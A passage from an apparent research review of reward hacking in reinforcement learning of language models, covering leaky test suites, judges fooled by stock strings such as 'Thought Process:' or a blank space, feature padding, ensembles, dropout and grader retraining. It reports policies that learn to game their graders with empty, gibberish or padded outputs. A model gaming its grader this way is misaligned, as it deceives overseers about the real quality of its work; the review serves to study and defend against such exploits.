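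For missing tests, the best evidence is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which used flaws already present in a popular set of short Python problems. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, without a KL penalty. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each group had five seeds and ran for 400 steps.

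The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the stricter tests. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the larger kind of suite, the group trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This excludes a large average loss from the original tests under these conditions, but not a small one. Both groups gained only about 2 to 3 points over the starting model, which also limits how much the original tests could have harmed learning.

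Wrong programs kept earning reward throughout. On problems where the starting model's outputs had revealed gaps in the tests, 45.9 percent of rewarded rollouts failed the stricter suite, compared with 2.1 percent on the other problems. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs in the classified set that failed the stricter suite, just under half were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as errors in the stricter tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

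The share of rewarded rollouts that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last. This is surprising under a purely local account of reinforcement, because some groups rewarded only these programs. In about 12 percent of groups with at least one passing rollout, no rollout also passed the stricter tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them.

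The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent flaws, untrained models' outputs that passed the original tests contained the characteristic wrong result at least as often as trained models' did. On the largest of these problems, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. This pattern resembles the effect of the filter, which makes accepted outputs more common without changing their relative proportions. The narrow exploits in the multiplication experiment declined instead, and nobody has measured the cross-prompt pushes in the programming runs, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

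Longer training runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B showed no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because its runs had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might still learn to look for gaps in the tests.

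### Growth from the exploit's existing share

An exploit's existing share matters as well as its generality. If x is the exploit's share of accepted outputs, the two influences that Moya and colleagues identified combine into an equation for its log-odds:

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = m(1 − m)(L + xB)

L is the effect of what the policy learns from correct outputs and can be positive or negative. B measures the difference between the weight changes that favour exploits and those that favour correct answers, and can't be negative. If L = −1 and B = 4, the exploit's share shrinks when below a quarter and grows when above it. The term xB grows with the share, so each gain makes further growth more likely as long as L and B stay the same.

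In simulations with a simple policy, reward and correctness both improved when exploits initially made up 10 percent of accepted outputs. At 30 percent, correctness improved at first and then declined while reward kept rising. At 50 percent, correctness declined throughout. Correctness falls once the shift towards exploits removes more correct answers than the rising pass rate adds.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two positions but wrong earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Supervised training before GRPO used equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, along with rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2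 percent were correct.

The copied hints differed from prompt to prompt, but the model could apply the same copying rule to every prompt. This probably helped copying beat honest solving. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because copying was also easier than making every replacement correctly.

### What audits add to the training record

The training record cannot reveal these errors. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. In the first, every accepted output is correct, and in the second, some are exploits. Since the verifier returns the same rewards in both, training from the same starting weights with the same random choices produces the same outputs and updates. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore gives the same result in both worlds and is wrong in one.

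The same argument applies to any correction based only on the record. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of one group of accepted outputs and raises that of another. It helps if the first group contains the exploits and does harm if that group contains the correct answers. The argument does not rule out a monitor that has information about what the task requires and can detect a copied hint, because that information comes from outside the record.

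Audits supply this knowledge, and Moya and colleagues use the audit results to lower the probability of confirmed exploits. Because correct answers depend on the same weights, this correction can make them less likely too. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability that the remaining correction takes from exploits must go to correct answers.

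In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2 percent. These results depend on accurate audits that catch enough exploits. With very sparse audits, the estimated correction can become too noisy to counteract the exploit reliably.

### Padding under an exact grader

In most programming environments, even the stricter tests are imperfect, which makes it hard to know how much an exploit lowers true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the policy explains the decision by citing features. Since there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can work out exactly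 which features determine each decision. The exact grader penalizes explanations for omitting relevant features and for citing irrelevant ones.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several degraded graders. The exact grader also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect training. One degraded grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. A model can pass this check on almost any request by padding its answer with nearly every feature, so padding is a general exploit.

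In one run, the degraded grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. Under the degraded grader, the number of features cited rose from about 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. A different grader that rewarded relevant citations but ignored irrelevant ones led to the same padding, with a true score of 0.692.

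Another grader used an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. It was just as repeatable, but it made errors only on requests where that rule mattered. Models trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact reward. This is consistent with the difference between general and narrow exploits, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of generality. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the result to the outdated grader still ranking most explanations correctly.

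A lower true score does not by itself indicate an exploit. True scores were also lower, at 0.678 and 0.648, when each feature had a 15 percent chance of having its grading flipped between cited and not cited. The models trained this way did not start citing many more features, so their lower scores probably came from a weaker training signal.

The model that had learned to pad also did so on rules it had not seen. On real access policies with unfamiliar features, it cited nearly all the relevant features along with many irrelevant ones. Its combined score was the highest of any model tested, because these policies happened to favour broad citation. In ten further training runs with other models and settings, the grader that ignored padding always led to a lower true score than the exact reward. But the difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the roughly 0.22 in the original runs,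 and in three cases it was within two standard errors of zero.

### Consistency across prompts as a separate cause

Li, Pandey and Chen's verifier was perfectly repeatable in every setting, and in the main experiment it accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt. Changing only which accepted wrong answers the prompts shared changed whether training removed the exploit. Consistency across prompts can therefore help entrench an exploit, independently of whether the grader's verdicts are repeatable.

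For an inconsistent grader, the formula g − m becomes gq − m, where the exploit earns reward with probability q on a share g of its uses and never on the others. Suppose the mean reward m is 0.4. If a gap in a repeatable test suite always rewards the exploit on a fifth of its uses, the push is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If an unpredictable judge accepts a different exploit 60 percent of the time on every problem, the push is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training would reinforce only the judge's exploit. This comparison assumes that the policy can't learn which problems have the gap, and no experiment so far has tested it by varying repeatability and generality independently.

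The number of errors in a grader is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. Li, Pandey and Chen varied the number of wrong answers accepted per prompt from one to eight. They also varied generality, the number of prompts that accept the same wrong answers, by a factor of eight. Generality accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how much the odds of wrong answers changed, and the false-positive rate accounted for 12 percent.

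They also tested a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on every prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to each. They compared removing the common answer with removing the specific ones, and either repair removed 64 errors. At the learning rate used for the main result, the policy reached 98.7 percent accuracy after the first repair and 90.9 percent after the second. At three times that learning rate, the gap widened to 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 after both repairs, so the training curves did not show the difference.

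## How consistently learned graders reward the same trick

The argument against deterministic graders assumes that a learned grader rewards a given trick only some of the time. Many developers consider learned graders more dangerous. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on rule-based rewards because its researchers expected a policy to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. Gupta and Joshi call this a sound reason for choosing rules, but add that a learned grader is more dangerous only if the policy can trigger its false positives.

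DeepSeek's reasoning is about how many exploits a grader has, while the argument against deterministic graders is about how often a grader rewards each exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers of mathematics answers, and more than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. Their main fault was rejecting about 14 percent of correct answers. A language model that judges free text has far more potential exploits, because any wording might mislead it.

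Even if a learned grader rarely rewards the typical trick, a policy that tries many tricks can still find one that the grader rewards consistently. Suppose each trick has a 5 percent chance of being one that the grader almost always accepts. The chance of finding at least one such trick is 23 percent among five tricks and 92 percent among fifty. Training needs only one, so how often the grader accepts the most successful tricks matters more than its average acceptance rate.

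### Stock phrases that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered some very reliable exploits when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge read the question, the response and a reference answer, then replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26 percent of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90 percent of the model's responses to these questions.

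Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The judges ran at temperature 0, so randomness had little effect and the acceptance rates mostly show the share of questions on which a response works. The table gives the rates for "Thought process:" on general questions and on three sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to a difficult competition (AIME).

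| Judge | General questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

On mathematics, the first two judges reward this phrase almost as reliably as a flawed test suite rewards an early exit. Honest attempts would have to succeed about 80 to 90 percent of the time to be rewarded as often. The other judges better fit the assumption that rewards for exploits are inconsistent, since the phrase works on some questions but fails on most.

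On hard problems, a trick can earn more reward than honest solving even if the grader accepts it only about half the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models that Huang and colleagues trained solved about 93 percent of GSM8K problems but only 15 to 20 percent of those from AIME 2024. On GSM8K, the trick GPT-4o accepted most often was the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step.", at 53.6 percent, well below the models' solve rate. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 56.2 percent of AIME problems, nearly three times the better model's solve rate. This comparison is rough because Claude's figure covers AIME problems going back to 1983, while the models' results are for 2024 only.

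Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. Such a judge would accept an empty response to any problem it could solve. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the ten responses fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so this explanation is at best partial.

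A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to mislead small judges with deceptive formatting and calculations, while GPT-4o resisted. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses 66.8 percent of the time overall, compared with 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

### An exploit that began with a low pay rate

Huang and colleagues observed a similar failure in a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that they had trained specifically to check answers. A rule-based checker graded each response first, and the verifier re-examined the ones the checker rejected. On a fixed set of responses to mathematics problems, fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers that the verifier recognised from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68 to 73 percent.

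After about 450 iterations of training against the learned grader, the policy's reward rose sharply while the separate grades GPT-4o gave its answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

These exploits earned more reward than tests on fixed inputs had suggested. On 471 problems, the verifier accepted meaningless symbols 29.5 percent of the time and gibberish 10.6 percent of the time. But these are averages over different strings, and a policy can settle on the ones that work best, as it did with Wong and colleagues' monitors. Since the reward rose as the exploits spread, the strings the policy chose must have been accepted more often than the answers they replaced.

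Before fine-tuning, the same model had accepted symbols 23.6 percent of the time and gibberish 20.8 percent, yet the policy trained against it did not learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploits. Chance in sampling could also explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues then trained a policy against xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted about 1 percent or less of each main type of trick. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training, and the policy did not collapse. On this evidence, the discriminative verifier was safer because it rejected the tricks consistently. They think that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that training a verifier to choose between right and wrong teaches it to ignore superficial features.

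### Exploits that policies find late or never

Some policies train against a flawed judge for hundreds of steps without exploiting it. This could mean that the judge rewards the exploit inconsistently or that the policy seldom produces it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the judging, which helps separate these explanations. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

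| Rewarded feature | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Specific format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | Never | – |
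| Specific format | Health | Never | – |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, measured over the first 60 steps. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful responses, and policies took longest to exploit it. This resembles the conditional advantage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because learning to do the task suppresses features that usually accompany poor work.

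The second judge gave the bonus every time it detected the feature, so an intermittent reward can't explain the delays or the two cases without exploitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that in those two cases the feature was too rare for the policy to discover it in time.

The format bias did have something like a low reward rate, but the policy caused it. When asked directly for the format, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66 percent of trials, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the other features. Use of the format also spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

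*Which Loopholes Get Found?* changed only the policy and kept the same judge, which accepted every answer that was not in the required box. One policy, seeded with such answers before training, began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the judge. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with ten random seeds in which five policies collapsed under a pass-or-fail judge of mathematics answers, mostly by producing empty outputs.

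Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental exploit in one of 16 training runs. The runs combined four models with four reward mixtures, and in 12 of them GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions as part of the reward. In the run that trained Qwen3-4B only on factual questions, the share of held-out questions it appeared to answer correctly jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent at around step 400. The model had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections, and GPT-4o accepted many of them even though they were wrong.

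In a separate end-of-training sample of 150 held-out questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of the responses, but only 6.7 percent contained the correct answer. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, 95 to 97 percent received the same grade every time, even though the original judge sampled at temperature 0.5. The exploit therefore worked consistently, but only on some of the questions.

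The other models could have benefited from the same bias. GPT-4o accepted their answers 7 to 13 percentage points more often after it reformatted them without changing the content. So the bias was present in all 12 runs that used the judge, but only one policy learned to exploit it.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and lowered the temperature to 0, and the exploit has not appeared in any run since. This is weak evidence about randomness because the prompt and the temperature changed together and the exploit was already rare. Still, the policy exploited the more random of the two judges.

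### Combining several verdicts

A developer who doesn't trust a single verdict can sample the same judge several times or use several judges. The effect on an exploit depends on how the developer combines the verdicts and on whether the verdicts vary independently.

Suppose a judge accepts an exploit 60 percent of the time and a correct output 95 percent of the time, and never accepts an ordinary failure. The developer collects five verdicts on each output. Averaging them makes the reward the share of acceptances, which leaves the exploit's mean reward at 0.6 but makes individual rewards vary less. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 if at least three verdicts are acceptances, and taking the minimum gives 1 only if all five are. The last column of the table shows how many problems a model must solve honestly to match the exploit's average reward.

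| Rule | Exploit's average reward | Correct output's average reward | Honest solve rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.60 | 0.95 | 63% |
| Average of five independent verdicts | 0.60 | 0.95 | 63% |
| Majority of five independent verdicts | 0.68 | 0.999 | 68% |
| Minimum of five independent verdicts | 0.08 | 0.77 | 10% |
| Any of these rules, all five verdicts identical | 0.60 | 0.95 | 63% |

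A majority vote helps if a single grading rewards the exploit less than half the time. If that rate is 0.3, the vote lowers the exploit's average reward to 0.16. If the rate is above one half, the vote makes the exploit more reliable. Taking the minimum of the grades is much stricter, but it also lowers the reward for correct outputs.

The last row applies if the verdict depends entirely on the question and the wording. Asking the same judge again then produces the same answer, so no rule for combining the answers changes the result. Su's five gradings were close to this case, so taking the minimum of five samples would have removed little of the exploit's reward.

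Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement among the judges, such as the standard deviation of their scores. If three of five judges accept an output, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the reward is 0.11. If all five accept an exploit, there is no penalty and it keeps its full reward.

In GRPO, averaging verdicts can even strengthen an exploit. Suppose a group contains seven failures that no judge accepts and one exploit that a judge accepts 60 percent of the time. With a single verdict, the exploit receives an advantage of +2.65 in 60 percent of such groups. With the average of five independent verdicts, it receives the same advantage in 99 percent of them, because one favourable verdict gives it a reward of 0.2, which is enough for the full +2.65. If a judge accepts the exploit only 10 percent of the time, averaging raises the share of groups that reinforce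 it from 10 to 41 percent. On problems that the policy can't solve honestly, averaging therefore makes a learned grader behave more like a fixed test suite.

Zhao and colleagues tested majority votes over five samples, together with a prompt that asked the judge to reason step by step. Some acceptance rates fell and others rose. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the ten empty responses fell from 51.4 to 5.3 percent on general questions but rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent, while LLaMA3-8B's rate on AIME fell from 82 to about 8 percent. The new prompt probably caused most of these changes, because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.2 and would have differed little.

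### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different judges should produce more disagreement than sampling one judge repeatedly. In 2023, Coste and colleagues studied two ways to combine reward models, taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that year in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble helps less the more often its members share an error.

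Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

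effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. At the same correlation, no number of additional judges could raise it above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7 percent and its best member scored 84.2 percent.

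Shared errors considerably weaken the minimum of several judges' verdicts. Suppose nine judges each accept an exploit 60 percent of the time. If their verdicts were independent, all nine would accept it only 1 percent of the time. If they instead all gave the same verdict in 39.1 percent of cases and voted independently otherwise, which produces the correlation that Kohli measured, all nine would accept it about 24 percent of the time. If each judge also accepts correct outputs 95 percent of the time, with verdicts shared in the same way, a model working honestly must solve 32 percent of problems to match the exploit's acceptance rate, compared with only 1.6 percent if the judges were independent.

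Kohli measured errors on ordinary sentences, and errors on deliberate tricks might be more correlated or less. A unanimous panel can't accept a trick more often than its strictest member does, so Zhao and colleagues' results give an upper limit. On GSM8K, a panel of Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet would accept "Thought process:" at most 2.6 percent of the time. But a policy could switch to a colon, for which the limit is 15.0 percent. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a policy against combined judges of this kind, so it is unknown how quickly a policy would find the tricks that all members accept.

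### Random dropout and binned scores

A developer can also add randomness inside a learned grader. Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network on each run, so a reward model with dropout scores the same output slightly differently each time.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a short proof that random dropout in the reward model does not remove the incentive to exploit it. Training maximises the expected reward over both the policy's outputs and the dropout. Because the dropout doesn't depend on the output, averaging over it first gives a fixed reward function equal to each output's average score. Any exploit with a high average score is therefore still rewarded. The paper cites earlier experiments with image models in which dropout rates above 95 percent still ended in collapse.

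The proof concerns which policy earns the most reward, so randomness may still change the course of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removed about 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from a judge's rubric, using the same selection for every response in a group. The experiments trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in two domains. Dropping criteria reduced reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge from another model family, without measurably hurting performance on the training task.

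GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this benefit. Suppose a policy can exploit one criterion, and scores on it vary twice as much within a group as scores on a criterion the policy can't exploit. If both criteria always count, GRPO divides them by the same standard deviation, so a point on either counts equally. If each is instead removed independently half the time, the other criterion is sometimes the only one left. GRPO then divides by its smaller standard deviation, so each point counts for more. On average, a point on that criterion counts about 1.5 times as much as a point on the exploitable one. The policy still gains from the exploit, but the exploit dominates the update less.

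Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used dropout for a different purpose. They argue that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. One prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave a player who had won nothing −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

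These differences are not random, so a policy can learn to exploit whatever causes them. If seven equally good responses score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.52 because of its style, GRPO reinforces the eighth as strongly as if it were the only correct one. Averaging repeated scores would preserve the difference and might make it clearer.

Viswanathan and colleagues instead run the reward model several times with dropout to estimate how uncertain its scores are. They use this estimate to sort responses into groups and give every response in a group the same reward. In the example, all eight responses would receive the same reward and produce no update. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, this can remove all oversensitivity without confusing good responses with bad ones, provided that irrelevant features shift a score by less than half the gap between neighbouring levels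 of quality.

Policies trained with raw scores on a mixture of instruction-following and an irrelevant stylistic reward exaggerated the style and followed instructions less well, while policies trained with binned scores kept following instructions. In more realistic training with popular reward models, binning was never significantly worse than the raw scores and often much better. Binning can't remove an exploit that shifts a score by more than the gap between good and bad responses, as when a judge accepts "Thought process:" outright and so already gives it the highest score available.

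## Retraining the grader, and what the policy does when an exploit stops paying

When a learned grader accepts a trick, its developers can sample new outputs from the policy, label them and retrain the grader on them. If the new grader rejects the trick, the policy can earn reward only by doing the task or by finding another trick, which would start the cycle again. Patching a test suite changes the rewards in the same way, because an early exit that used to pass now fails. In both cases, the outcome depends on how common the exploit has become before the fix.

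### Takeover time and update time

In the replicator equation, the log-odds of an exploit grow at the rate q − s, the gap between its pay rate and the honest pass rate. Once the grader stops rewarding the exploit, q is 0 and the log-odds fall at the rate s, because the exploit now loses probability only when honest attempts succeed. If the exploit grew for a time T before the correction, returning it to its starting share takes

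T(q − s)/s

If the grader always rewarded the exploit and a fifth of honest attempts succeed, the recovery takes four times as long as the exploit's growth did. The slower form of GRPO gives the same ratio. Both calculations assume that s, the success rate of honest attempts, stays at 0.2, but a policy that has mostly cheated may have become worse at the task, which would slow the recovery further.

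The table shows the growth of such an exploit from a starting share of 0.1 percent. The third column concerns the new labels. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, so pairs in which exactly one response uses the exploit are the most useful for exposing it.

| Time of the update | Exploit's share of outputs | Useful pairs per 1,000 | Time to undo the growth |
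|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 5% | 98 | 20 |
| 8.6 | 50% | 500 | 34 |
| 12 | 94% | 119 | 48 |
| 17.3 | 99.9% | 2 | 69 |

An update after 2 units of time is too early for the labels to cover much of the exploit. After 17.3 units, nearly every pair contains two exploits, so the reward model learns little about what is wrong with both.

Developers have more time to update the grader when it rewards an exploit inconsistently. If they update it after 12 units, an exploit rewarded every time has reached 94 percent of outputs, one rewarded 80 percent of the time has reached 57 percent, and one rewarded half the time has reached 3.5 percent.

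If the grader is corrected late, the policy may just switch to another exploit. Suppose the first exploit makes up 99.9 percent of outputs when it stops earning reward, and the rest is split equally between honest attempts, a fifth of which succeed, and a second exploit that always earns reward. After 7.6 units of time, the second exploit is as common as the first, while honest attempts still make up only about 0.1 percent of outputs.

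In real runs, developers can have little time to update the grader before an exploit takes hold. The exploits that took hold in the experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues all appeared within 500 steps, so updating the grader every 500 steps would have been too late to prevent them.

### Four rounds of new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of the whole cycle, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, this model labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the smaller model for 6,000 steps.

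The researchers measured overoptimisation, in which the policy raises the learned score without satisfying the labeller's preferences. It tended to shrink over successive rounds, but some remained after the fourth round in every design. For most methods, gains in true score got smaller after three rounds.

Training each new reward model on the labels from every round so far worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample of all the labels. The pair counts above suggest that this is partly because few new comparisons can expose a trick once it has spread through the latest outputs, while labels from earlier rounds still cover other kinds of response.

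These models are very small by current standards, and the labeller was also a model, so a trick that fooled it would have counted as an improvement. Still, the result supports retraining as a way to reduce exploitation over several rounds. A single correction is less reliable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, explains that training shifts the outputs towards whatever the verifier still gets wrong, so a fix that works in one round may fail in the next.

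### Scorers that change with the policy

Some graders change during training without new labels. Self-certainty, for example, rewards a policy for confidence in its own answers, and developers can calculate it with a frozen model or with the policy's current weights (online). Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy exploited the frozen scorer near step 100, while the online scorer kept working for 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, online self-certainty also collapsed.

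Another reward of this kind treats the policy's most common answer as the correct one. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of this reward fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. Such a scorer changes with the policy but receives no outside information about which answers are right, so if the policy drifts until a wrong answer is its most common one, the scorer rewards that answer.

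*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds outside information by training a model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs, and using its score as a reward. In the test environment, Countdown-Code, the policy must solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also rewrite the file that tests its solution. With the discriminator as the only reward, the policy seldom hacked but improved little at the puzzle. The paper hypothesises that when the discriminator supplements the test reward, an exploit's reward falls once it becomes common, because it is then easy to recognise as model-written.

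If an exploit earns less reward as it spreads, its share of outputs can settle at an intermediate level. Suppose the exploit earns 1 − p when its share of outputs is p. It stops spreading when 1 − p equals the pass rate of honest attempts, so it levels off at 80 percent of outputs if 20 percent of honest attempts pass, and at 30 percent if 70 percent pass. Even if the grader adapts immediately, then, the exploit stays rare only when most honest attempts pass. If the grader adapts late, the exploit can overshoot this level first.

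### A judge hardened before training

Developers can also look for exploits themselves and retrain the grader before the policy finds them. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested this with a 30-billion-parameter judge of mathematics answers. They searched for short responses that language models could plausibly produce and that the judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy against the original judge in ten runs and against the fine-tuned judge in ten more. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 outputs.

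| MATH problems, ten runs per judge | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong outputs accepted per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Correct outputs over the whole run | 15.4% | 19.0% |

With the original judge, 88 percent of the accepted wrong outputs were empty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies that collapsed became locked into their exploit within about 170 steps. On GSM8K's easier problems, three of ten runs passed the threshold of 200 with the original judge and none did with the hardened one.

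The hardened judge could still be fooled. A fresh search on two other models found 3,954 new strings, and for 10.25 percent of the problems, at least one of them fooled this judge. For other hardened judges, the figure ranged from 8.75 to 31 percent. These rates overstate what a policy could easily exploit, because they count a problem if any of the almost 4,000 strings works on it. A policy would need to find one string that works on many problems or learn which string works on which problem. Searches that used two of the hardened judges' own outputs produced 50 candidates in one case and 807 in the other, and none worked.

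Changing the judge can also replace one exploit with another. When Li, Wu and Liu used a different verifier, which writes out its reasoning, all five runs collapsed. When a response was cut short, the verifier filled in the missing answer and then approved the response. A larger, 7-billion-parameter policy relied less on exploits under the original 30-billion-parameter judge, but in three runs the judge still accepted between 96 and 191 wrong outputs.

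These runs used the hardened judge from the first step, so they are evidence that repairing a judge before training can prevent an exploit from spreading. They do not test whether the same repair would have corrected a policy that already gave empty answers.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

Under GRPO, repairing the grader after an exploit has taken over the policy can leave almost no training signal. Suppose 99.9 percent of rollouts use the exploit and the repaired grader gives those rollouts zero reward. A group of eight contains at least one other rollout with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent. In the remaining groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the exploit does not become less likely.

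Even the rare group with a different output produces an update only if that output earns reward. The probability of at least one honest success in a group is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)s)⁸

| Exploit's share p | Group contains another output | Group contains a success, s = 0.2 | Group contains a success, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 57% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 57% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
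| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.016% |

If the policy uses the exploit in 99.9 percent of attempts and a fifth of its honest attempts succeed, about one group in 625 produces an update. That update strongly reinforces the successful attempt. Recovery would therefore start very slowly and speed up as honest attempts became more common.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the same kind of stall in the opposite situation, where nearly every rollout passed. One of their graders checked only whether the policy's decision was right, not its explanation. The policy soon got every decision right, and 137 of 150 steps produced no learning signal. The true score of its explanations was 0.731 before training and 0.714 at the end.

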